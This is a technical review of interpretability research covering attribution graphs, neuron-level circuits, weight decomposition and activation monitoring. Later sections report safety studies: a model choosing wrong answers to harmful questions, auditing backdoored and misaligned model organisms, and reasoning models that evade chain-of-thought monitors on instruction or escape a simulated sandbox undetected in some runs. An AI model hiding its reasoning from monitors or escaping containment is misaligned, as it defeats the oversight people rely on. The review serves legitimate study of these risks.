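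The local replacement model reproduces every activation and output of the original model on that prompt because the researchers built it to do so. The match is therefore not evidence that the two models work in the same way, and they could still respond differently to a change in the middle of the computation.

Freezing makes the arithmetic simple. Apart from each feature's threshold, everything between two features is now linear, so the influence of a source feature $s$ on a target feature $t$ is a product:

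$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of the source, $h_t$ is the target's total input before the threshold, and $w_{s\to t}$ is called a virtual weight. The virtual weight measures how well the vectors that $s$ writes match the pattern that $t$ reads, after the residual stream and the frozen attention heads have carried them there:

$$w_{s \to t} = \sum_{l_s \le l < l_t} d_{s,l}^{\top}\, J_l\, e_t$$

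where $d_{s,l}$ is what $s$ writes at layer $l$, $J_l$ is the matrix for the journey, and $e_t$ is the encoder pattern of $t$.

An attribution graph draws these products as edges. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the possible output tokens, and error nodes for the differences that the researchers added. With made-up numbers, a feature that promotes the word "Austin" might have these inputs:

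| Source | Activation | Virtual weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" feature | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "say a capital" feature | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| feature for another Texan city | 2 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| error node | | | 0.4 |

The edges add up to 3.0. If the threshold is 1.5, the feature is active with a value of 3.0. Without the "Texas" edge, the sum would be 1.0 and the feature would be inactive.

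### Pruning the graph and checking it

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To find the important ones, Ameisen and colleagues ignore the signs and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to one. In the example, "Texas" gets 2.0 out of 4.2, or 48%. If the "Austin" feature in turn supplies half the input to the output token, this path gives "Texas" 24% of the influence on the answer. Adding up all paths of every length gives each node a total:

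$$B = \hat{A} + \hat{A}^2 + \hat{A}^3 + \dots = (I - \hat{A})^{-1} - I$$

where $\hat{A}$ holds the rescaled edges and $I$ is the identity matrix. The program then removes the nodes and edges with little influence. With the default settings, this cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and loses about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains.

A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes. Researchers label each feature by reading the texts on which it is most active, then group features that play the same role. For example, they can treat three features for the word "digital" in different contexts as one step if all that matters is that the word begins with "D". No automatic method did this well enough in 2025, so the simplified diagrams in both papers depend on human judgement.

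The final step is to change features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph. The researchers usually set a group of features to the negative of their normal values. The graph can be wrong about the effects on later layers, but in the layers where the researchers hold activations fixed, the effects on other features match the graph automatically, as Lindsey and colleagues point out. They therefore treat changes in the model's output as the most important evidence.

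Broader tests gave mixed results. Across pairs of features, the influence shown in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the earlier feature in the original model. Ameisen and colleagues also made the same changes to the local replacement model and the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew substantially over further layers, so a single link in a graph is more trustworthy than a long chain.

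### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". The model could have memorised the connection between Dallas and Austin, or it could have identified the state first. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activated features that promote naming a capital. Both groups then activated features that promote "Austin". The graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model used both strategies at once.

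When the researchers inhibited the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals, but the features for naming a capital hardly changed. When the researchers inhibited the capital-naming features instead, the model continued with something other than a capital.

The researchers got more specific evidence by swapping the state features. They took the California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, inserted them into the Dallas prompt and suppressed the Texas features. The model answered "Sacramento". If it had relied only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, this change should not have produced California's capital. Some swaps with places that aren't US states also worked but needed stronger changes, which suggests that those features fitted the circuit less well.

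The intermediate step also appears in questions about other places and in another model. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, built graphs for 100 such questions in Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google. The intermediate place was a US state in half of the questions and a country in the other half. An automatic procedure found features for this place in 97 of the graphs. Suppressing these features lowered the probability of the right capital, and doubling them raised it, even on questions that the model had got wrong.

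### Rhymes and sums

Given a line ending in "grab it", Haiku completed the rhyming couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break, so the model had begun planning the rhyme before it wrote the second line, even though it produces one token at a time. Steering these features at the line break changed the last word, but steering them at other positions had no effect. The planned word also influenced the words leading up to it, such as "like".

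In 25 other poems, Lindsey and colleagues inserted a feature for either "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended the line with that word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan, or the transcoder had no features for some of the words.

For 36 + 59, the graph showed two calculations in parallel. One estimated the sum as roughly 92. The other used a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which implies a final 5. Together they gave 95. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the last digit but not the rough size, giving 98. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1, which did not correspond to anything in the graph.

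The 6-plus-9 feature was also active in texts without any explicit sum, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. That volume appeared in 1995, which a model can work out from the volume number and the journal's founding date. Replacing the feature with one for 9 plus 9 changed the predicted year to 1998. This matters when looking for the training data behind the feature, because a search for arithmetic text would have missed the citation.

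### Where the graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that these examples are success stories. They estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then the findings covered only a small part of the mechanism.

Error nodes are one reason the graph explains only part of an answer. They influence other nodes but have no inputs of their own, so a path traced back to one ends there. Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much this matters. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that comes from tokens and features rather than errors, with more weight on influential nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the answer that traces back to the prompt rather than to an error node. For one example prompt, completeness was 0.80 and replacement was 0.61. The replacement score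 is lower because errors add up along a path. If errors supplied 10% of the input at every step, only $0.9^4$, or about 66%, of the influence would be free of them after four steps.

Circuit tracing works worst on unusual prompts, which include many of the prompts that matter for safety. In one test, a user disguised a request for password-stealing software with scrambled spelling and capitals, and Haiku refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal.

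The graphs also leave out inactive features, although a feature being inactive can determine the answer. Haiku has features that promote declining to answer, and recognising a famous name suppresses them. Explaining why the model answered a question about Michael Jordan therefore requires explaining why those features were inactive. The researchers found them by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin", but this method depends on a good guess about which prompts to compare.

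Some features are also narrower than their labels. Haiku completed twelve prompts with the word "during", yet no single feature was active on all twelve. A larger transcoder makes fewer errors but tends to split concepts more finely.

### Explaining where attention goes

Because the method freezes attention, its graphs show what information the attention heads moved between tokens but not why they attended to those tokens. Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after another "Aunt". The graph has an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the predicted next word, "Sally", but it omits the more interesting step, how the model selected that word among all the others. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options without showing how the model identified B as the right answer.

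Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled part of this gap. Before the softmax, a head's attention score depends on the vector at the current position (the query side) and the vector at the position it might attend to (the key side). If one writes both vectors as sums of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

$$\text{score} = x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j \left(v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, u_j\right) + \text{terms with errors and constants}$$

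Here $a_i$ and $v_i$ are the activations and directions of the features at the query position, $b_j$ and $u_j$ are those at the key position, and $W_{QK}$ is a matrix of the head's learned weights. For example, if the feature "a multiple-choice answer comes next" has activation 2 at the current position, "correct answer" has activation 3 on option B, and the term in brackets is 0.5, this pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score for option B. Kamath and colleagues call these contributions query-key attributions.

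The researchers also had to find out which attention heads carry each edge. With transcoders, information can pass through many heads between two features, and the number of possible routes grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. So they used sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, which makes each edge span one layer and depend on single heads. The drawback is that edges through MLP layers are no longer exactly linear and may hold only for the prompt being studied.

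In the Aunt Sally example, the heads matched features for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers kept the heads from matching the aunt and uncle features, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted typical names for aunts. They had to intervene on 3% to 10% of all heads. Freezing the attention of the remaining heads more than halved the number needed, probably because other heads otherwise compensate, as the backup name movers did in GPT-2 small.

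The model's answer to the multiple-choice question depended on a feature for correct answers, which was active on "1945". The attention heads tended to attend to whichever option had this feature active. The researchers couldn't trace how the model had computed that 1945 was correct, because error nodes obscured the inputs coming from other tokens.

In another case, the model judged whether a banana is yellow. One set of attention heads attended to "banana" if the stated colour fitted, and another set did so if it clashed. Changing "yellow" to "red" in the input to these heads' attention flipped the answer from "Yes" to "No". The researchers had guessed that the model would first recall the banana's colour and then compare it with the stated one, but they found no clear sign of this.

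The method explains each position's score separately, but the softmax weights each position relative to the others, so a complete account must also explain why the other positions scored lower. A head's role on one kind of prompt can also be misleading. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) used *HeadVis*, an open tool for inspecting heads, to re-examine a head that selects multiple-choice answers. None of its strongest examples in ordinary text were multiple-choice questions. The head seems to have a more general role of finding earlier content that the model is about to repeat. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* offers an alternative method that looks for interpretable parts of the space in which queries and keys match.

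### Why a model gave wrong answers to harmful questions

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, applied query-key attributions to a behaviour that looks like deliberate deception. They gave Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers each, and it got all of them right. When they put a statement of harmful intent before each question, accuracy fell to 48.1%, with Haiku choosing wrong answers rather than refusing.

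The feature for correct answers was still more active on the right option than on the wrong one in 93% of cases, which suggests that the model usually still had information about which answer was right. The heads that select answers often did not attend to the right option. They would have done so if the model had selected the right answer and then reversed it in a late layer.

The interference came from a feature that is normally active when the model detects harm and offers something safer. At the attention heads that select the answer, this feature interacted negatively with features for harmful content, which pulled attention away from the right option. Its interaction with the feature for correct answers was negligible. Suppressing this feature alone restored accuracy to 93%. Suppressing it only on the query side of some middle-layer heads worked equally well, which is strong evidence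 that the feature interferes through attention.

The accuracy of 48.1% fits better with two signals competing for the same heads than with a plan to mislead. A model that knew the right answers and consistently avoided them would score close to zero, while guessing between two options gives 50%. Whatever the cause, a user would receive wrong answers with no warning.

Parts of the mechanism remain unclear. Weakening a harm feature on the right option did not reliably restore correct answers, but strengthening it on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%. Harm detection may be spread over several features, and errors in the feature decomposition also played a part. The base model, before post-training, got all 129 questions right despite the harmful statements, so post-training must have introduced the behaviour or caused existing mechanisms to produce it. The internal trace can't show which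 training examples were responsible.

### Open tools and progress in 2026

Researchers outside Anthropic have tested the method on open-weight models. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 small. The resulting replacement model predicted the same next token as GPT-2 small 59% of the time. They then traced a prompt about a war lasting from one year to a later one, because others had already identified neurons that compare the two years.

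The transcoder found features that promote large years, but some differed from the known neurons. The feature with the most influence on one of the top answers promoted large years almost regardless of the starting year, so it could promote "62" for a war that began in '90. The known neurons' effects do depend on the starting year. Goodfire measured each feature in isolation, which may explain the mismatch. But the transcoder may also split the computation into different parts than the network does, and this would go unnoticed on a task whose mechanism wasn't already known.

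Free software now covers most of the process. The open library circuit-tracer builds the graphs, and *CLT-Forge* (2026) also trains the transcoders. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the same edge formula to models that take images as well as text.

Labelling and grouping used to take a researcher one to two hours per graph. Patel and colleagues had a language model do it for 3 to 6 cents on a heavily pruned graph and about 60 cents on a larger one. By automated measures, the language model's groups were at least as interpretable as human ones. They then annotated 1,000 graphs from Wikipedia sentences, had another model pick ten for review, and found two of the ten interesting. In one, river features were active before the model being traced completed "the North" with "Fork", although the prompt never mentioned water. On arithmetic, the automatic labels were too coarse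 to show the known structure.

A feature's label can mislead. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found two features that seemed to stand for the word "green". Only one affected the answer to a question about the colour of grass, while the other affected the numerical colour codes used in web pages. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.7 to pick out the influential feature in ten groups of similar-looking features. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random order averages 0.5, it scored 0.457 when given only the texts that most activated each feature. Adding the tokens each feature promotes and the later features it connects to improved the score to 0.355, which is still far from reliable.

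The transcoders have improved too. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained one for Qwen3-8B-Base, an open-weight model with 36 layers, and released it in November. Their method allows exactly 360 active features per token, with no fixed quota for each layer, instead of penalising active features. Most middle layers, which are the hardest to reproduce, received 12 to 14 features each, while the last layer received less than one on average. The transcoder left 27% of the variation in MLP outputs unexplained, compared with 32% for the older recipe. On 100 prompts, its average completeness score was 0.902 and its average replacement score was 0.617, so errors still supplied more than a third of the influence on the answer.

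Reducing these errors by scaling up takes a lot of computation. Doubling the number of features lowered the unexplained share by about 11% in the range that Zhuo and colleagues tested. If that trend continued, halving the share would take roughly 76 times as many features. The number of decoder matrices also grows with the square of the number of layers. A 36-layer model needs 666 of them, while transcoders that each cover one layer would need 36.

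A transcoder can also go out of date when the model changes. For *Circuit-Diff* (2026), researchers edited a single fact in a model's weights and kept the old transcoder. The replacement score typically fell by about 0.3 on prompts about that fact, but changed little on prompts about related facts. Training the transcoder further on general text didn't fix this. Developers who retrain a model but keep its old transcoder may therefore get less accurate traces of the behaviour they changed.

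Some of the learned features may largely duplicate the model's existing neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) concludes that many are "neurons in disguise". It also finds that transcoders reproduce the original model's predictions less well than the model's own MLP layers do when only some of their neurons are kept active.

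## Can a network be read directly from its neurons and weights?

If many transcoder features are near copies of neurons, it may be simpler to trace the neurons themselves. Researchers would not have to train a substitute for the MLP layers or add error nodes to the graphs to account for the substitute's mistakes. Several research groups argued in 2026 that tracing neurons works much better than most of the field had assumed.

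Evidence supported the earlier pessimism about polysemantic neurons, which respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Cammarata recalls two results from 2023 in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Goodfire, October 2026). In a small one-layer model, Anthropic's rater gave the median neuron 0 points out of 14 for interpretability, and a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In January 2026, Liu, Miao and colleagues still called neuron-level interpretation "fundamentally challenged by widespread polysemanticity" in *NeuronScope*.

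### What a gated neuron computes

In current open-weight models such as Llama 3 and Qwen3, each MLP neuron compares the incoming vector $x$ with two learned patterns, a gate pattern $g_n$ and an "up" pattern $u_n$:

$$a_n = \text{SiLU}(g_n \cdot x)\,(u_n \cdot x), \qquad \text{SiLU}(z) = z\,\sigma(z)$$

The function $\sigma$ rises from 0 to 1, so SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones to nearly zero. The neuron then adds $a_n w_n$ to the residual stream, where $w_n$ is a fixed output vector. For example, a gate match of 3 and an up match of 2 give an activation of about 5.7. If the up match is −2 instead, the activation is about −5.7, and the neuron subtracts the same vector. If the gate match is −3, the gate is closed and the activation stays near zero for both up matches.

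A gated neuron can therefore have one function when its activation is positive and another when it is negative. Researchers call these the neuron's two poles and examine each separately. A label that mixes them can make the neuron seem less coherent than it is.

Most earlier labels also came only from the texts that activate a neuron. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026), Shone and Dunlap of Anthropic's Fellows Program looked at what each neuron adds as well. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active in a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The prompts have almost nothing in common except the name John, which the neuron's automatic label doesn't mention. In both prompts, the neuron adds the token "John".

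Shone and Dunlap read the output vectors with the Jacobian lens, which translates a vector from the middle of the network into words. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, so one can compare neurons from different depths.

A neuron can pass this test and still be active in unrelated contexts, as the John neuron is, so the 1% figure doesn't mean that the other 99% of neurons each respond to only one thing. This may not matter much for tracing an answer, because the neuron's contribution is clear. It matters more for monitoring, because the John neuron is also active during Bible study and so can't serve as a reliable alarm for password cracking.

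### Small circuits made of neurons

Neurons had also done badly in circuit tracing, partly because of how researchers had measured them. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), at the research lab Transluce, report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons with sparse autoencoders used the entries of an MLP layer's output vector, each of which mixes contributions from all the layer's neurons. When they used the neurons' activations $a_n$ instead, the circuits became about 100 times smaller.

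Their benchmark asks for a verb that agrees with its subject, for instance "are" rather than "is" after "The parents". They rank neurons by estimated effect, keep the top ones, set every other neuron to its average activation, and measure how much of the model's preference for the right verb survives:

$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the logit of the right verb minus that of the wrong one. The formula compares the circuit $C$ with the full model $M$ and with a run in which every neuron is set to its average value. If $m$ were 4.8 for the circuit, 5 for the full model and 1 for the averaged run, the circuit would preserve $3.8/4$, or 95%. A second test sets the circuit's neurons to their averages instead and leaves the rest unchanged, which should remove almost all of the preference for the right verb. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons were enough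 for near-perfect results on both tests.

The researchers rank neurons by multiplying the difference in each neuron's activation between two prompts (such as "The parents" and "The parent") by a gradient. They compute the gradient in a simplified copy of the model, with the attention weights, the rescaling factors and the factor $\sigma$ frozen at their values for the prompt. This method needs one backward pass, while an older method needed ten in their set-up. They run the tests on the original model, so the simplification can only affect which neurons they choose. With this ranking, neurons matched sparse autoencoder features in circuit size and accuracy. The benchmark did not include cross-layer transcoders.

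Arora and colleagues repeated the Dallas example in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Their program found 257 neurons with a large effect on the answer "Austin". They picked 23 of these with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", that match the steps Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Steering any group except "state" changed the model's top prediction, and suppressing the "Texas" group made it name other states' capitals. On most of 50 similar questions, steering a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

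The agreement between two very different models and methods is encouraging. But the researchers knew which steps to look for, and they left 234 of the 257 neurons out of the diagram. Some labels also fit only loosely. One "Dallas" neuron responds mainly to Houston, and one "say Austin" neuron has a label about words ending in "un".

### How many neurons have one job?

In an essay based on preliminary audits of the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles do a single main job, though many of these also do a few minor, related things. About 7% do two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are still unexplained.

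The essay attributes most cases of apparent polysemanticity to what it calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron's job branches out during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Someone who saw only the trained neuron might call the combination arbitrary. In other cases, the apparent polysemanticity came from the tool used to examine the neurons. A neuron for the Titanic seemed to have unrelated jobs because the tool looked only at the preceding text, while the neuron was often detecting that "boat" would come next.

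The superposition hypothesis predicts that a network with too few neurons will combine unrelated concepts in the same neurons. Cammarata tested this on image-recognition networks across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks represented broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, rather than arbitrary mixtures. Anthropic's toy networks did develop superposition in training, so the dispute is about whether realistic networks do too. Cammarata's essay also found that sparse autoencoders mostly produced copies of existing neurons, as *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026) notes.

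Cammarata calls all this a working hypothesis, and concedes that the 90% depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as a single thing. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats, and a rater could count that as one thing or two. The figure is best taken as an expert's estimate.

A companion paper from November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), replaced some of this judgement with measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model divides each MLP layer into many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

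They then grouped each neuron's strong activations by their role, meaning which earlier neurons caused them and which later neurons used the result. Most neurons had a single role, or one that mattered far more than the others. Finally, AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron studied, and another model had to use it in three tests:

- Given a passage, the model predicted whether the neuron would be active in it, with 95% accuracy when the alternatives were random text.
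- It guessed the neuron's activation token by token. Switching a neuron off damages the model's predictions, and the guesses for strong activations repaired 73% of the damage that was repairable.
- It wrote texts that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

Random text is an easy comparison, because even a description as vague as "American geography" would separate a Colorado neuron's passages from most other writing. The token-by-token test is more demanding, and its result suggests that the descriptions capture much of how the neurons behave when they activate strongly. It is less informative about weak activations, which Tigges and colleagues describe less precisely.

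### Whether described neurons explain a behaviour

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended the sparsity result from one model to 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion weights. It allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose in the other three families that don't use a mixture of experts, by factors ranging from 1.4 in Granite to about six in Qwen3.

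Goodfire's figure also left out the shared expert, a part of the model that processes every token. Once inneratom-ai counted it, Goodfire's rule kept about 18% of the active neurons rather than 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together lowered the share needed to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens, though inneratom-ai has not checked this for the model Goodfire used.

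Individual neurons may still have describable functions, but these counts make it harder to get from the descriptions to an explanation. Even if each of 286,000 neurons had a perfect one-line label, nobody could read the list for a single token. Circuits for narrow tasks are much smaller, but the number of connections grows quickly. For subject-verb agreement, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections between neurons to preserve 80% of the behaviour. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that researchers need better ways to group them. Their method also freezes attention, so, like transcoder graphs, it doesn't explain why an attention head selected one token over another.

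Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so an investigator can still follow how the model recalls it. Deleting the fact is harder because there is no single neuron to remove.

### Neurons as tools for safety work

Some uses of neurons don't require a complete explanation. In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tried neurons in place of tools that need training. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons based on their descriptions, the passages that activated them most and the concepts they add.

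The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They are therefore most useful when no labelled examples exist, such as when a new kind of misuse appears. Their output vectors worked about as well for steering as vectors from trained methods.

*Neuron Persona Library* describes a larger steering experiment, which pushed each of the 442,368 MLP neurons in Qwen3-8B up and then down, and asked the model "Who are you?" each time. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or about 4%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. It said it was a smallpox virus when one neuron in layer 7 was pushed up. But the pushes were up to 1.25 times as long as a typical residual stream vector, so the results show what a neuron's output vector can cause at extreme strength, not what the neuron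 normally does.

Neurons also let auditors compare two versions of a model directly. Shone and Dunlap matched each neuron in a finetuned model with the same neuron before finetuning. They tested this on model organisms with backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off), emergent misalignment (broad bad behaviour after narrow training) and subliminal learning (traits picked up from seemingly unrelated data). The comparison helped an auditor find the planted behaviours. A transcoder trained on the original model might miss such changes, as happened with edited facts, whereas the neurons are part of the model being audited.

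Finetuning seemed mostly to reuse functions that neurons had already learned in pretraining. An auditor can therefore use a changed neuron to decide what kind of behaviour to test for, but not to identify the finetuning examples that caused the change. Much of what the neuron contributes may have been learned before the model saw those examples.

Unlearning means training a model to forget dangerous knowledge. In the same comparison, most of the unlearning methods that Shone and Dunlap tested on cybersecurity knowledge appeared to hide it rather than remove it. If the knowledge is only hidden, a model can fail a test of hazardous knowledge and still contain the facts.

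### Splitting up the weights

Neurons divide an MLP layer's weights at boundaries that the architecture sets. A mechanism could still span several neurons, and attention layers have no neurons at all. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, instead use training to find where to divide the weights. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, called subcomponents, plus a small remainder:

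$$W_l = \sum_c U_c^l\, (V_c^l)^\top + \Delta^l$$

Each subcomponent measures how well its input matches the vector $V_c$ and adds a corresponding amount of the vector $U_c$ to its output. Unlike a transcoder's features, the subcomponents and the remainder add up exactly to the original weights. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, in case the matrix contains that many mechanisms.

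Many sums would satisfy the equation, so the method looks for one in which each input needs few pieces. A second network estimates the importance $g_c$ of each subcomponent at each token. A value of 1 means that removing the piece would change the model's output, and 0 means that one can remove any part of it without effect. Training penalises high importance values, and checks the estimates by weakening the pieces:

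$$W_l' = \sum_c m_c\, U_c^l\, (V_c^l)^\top, \qquad g_c \le m_c \le 1$$

The output should stay almost the same for every permitted choice of the multipliers $m_c$. Removing all the supposedly unimportant pieces together is too weak a check. If one piece adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, so both would look unimportant, but removing only one would ruin the prediction. Random choices of multipliers might miss such a pair. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore use an adversary that searches for the most damaging choice, and train the pieces to withstand it.

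The researchers applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. Under standard training, the pieces gave a better trade-off than transcoders between reconstruction accuracy and the number of pieces in use, and they were about as easy to interpret. In the attention layers, most pieces spanned several heads. For example, two pieces together detect "it" followed by a verb such as "is". The researchers used what they had learned to change by hand how the model predicts emoticons, and the change had the effect they expected. This is stronger evidence of understanding than a good label, because they had to know which weights to change.

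If MLP layers packed many mechanisms into few neurons, we would expect the decomposition to find more active pieces than neurons. It found fewer, as Linsefors (2026) points out in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*. Linsefors, who worked on the method, expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not in the neurons. If this is right, MLP neurons could be reasonable units even though single entries of the residual stream are not. However, results from a four-layer model are only weak evidence about large models.

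In the post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers call the approach "more-or-less ready" for models that people care about, but the model they decomposed has less than a hundredth as many weights as Llama 3.1 8B. The method learns which weights belong together partly from when the model doesn't need them. A reply in the discussion of the paper concedes that the method would have trouble separating circuits in the same layer if the model used all of them at every token.

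## Can a model's internal state be read while it works?

A circuit explains one answer that someone has already chosen to study. A company that runs a model millions of times a day must first find out which runs need studying, and it can't build a graph for every token. Researchers therefore monitor models with readings of the activations that take less work to produce. These readings can reveal a warning sign, or roughly what the activations are about, but not how the network computed them.

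Until recently, developers could often rely on the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. A second model would read it and flag anything suspicious. Reading activations matters more now because models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

### Less reasoning in the text

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models before release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

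One test measures how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing out any steps. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the findings, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models reached only about six minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* used a broader set of tasks and found that the task length at which Astra succeeds half the time is probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly everything in the set. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that models might pass seven minutes by 2028.

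Better pretraining seems to be a major cause of unwritten reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without written steps when their base model has lower perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Some architecture changes have the same effect. A looped transformer, for example, runs some of its layers repeatedly on the same token, which allows more steps of unwritten reasoning than a standard design with the same layers. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) notes that Astra reportedly uses this design. OpenAI told Axios that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but that this was not intentional (*AI models are becoming unknowable*, 2026). If better pretraining is the cause, developers can't easily avoid the effect,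 because pretraining aims to lower perplexity.

Models are also getting better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models did this poorly and described this as good. By November, OpenAI had found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can improve this control. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra could evade monitors of its reasoning when instructed to, though the company saw no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text. The institute's tests also used explicit instructions, so they don't show how often models hide their reasoning in normal use.

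Monitoring a model's actions does not fully substitute for reading its internal state. The institute told models to escape from a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits a program's access, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it didn't refuse, 凤凰网科技 reports. For earlier models, this figure was below 15%. Mythos refused in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

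A model's written reasoning can be poor evidence even when the model has no reason to hide anything. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found that correct answers to grade-school mathematics problems often came with invalid reasoning, especially on harder problems. Some training also makes written reasoning less useful to monitors, though developers may be able to partly reverse this. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes training that encourages a model to keep as much information as possible about its output in its written reasoning. In models whose reasoning had been degraded by other training, this made the reasoning substantially more useful to monitors. It also helped activation probes predict safety-related behaviour.

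### Probes

Probes are the cheapest readers of activations. To build one for cheating, researchers collect examples with and without cheating, run the model on them, and save the activation vector $h$ at a chosen layer. They then fit a vector of weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

is close to 1 for the cheating examples and close to 0 for the others. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. During monitoring, the program calculates $p$ at each token and raises an alarm if it exceeds a threshold.

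An even simpler method averages the activations in each group and uses the difference between the averages as $w$. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the averages are (3, 1) for cheating and (1, 1) for honest work. The difference is (2, 0), so only the first entry of an activation affects its score. The point halfway between the averages scores 4, which can be the threshold. A new activation of (2.5, 7) scores 5, which is above the threshold and sets off the alarm.

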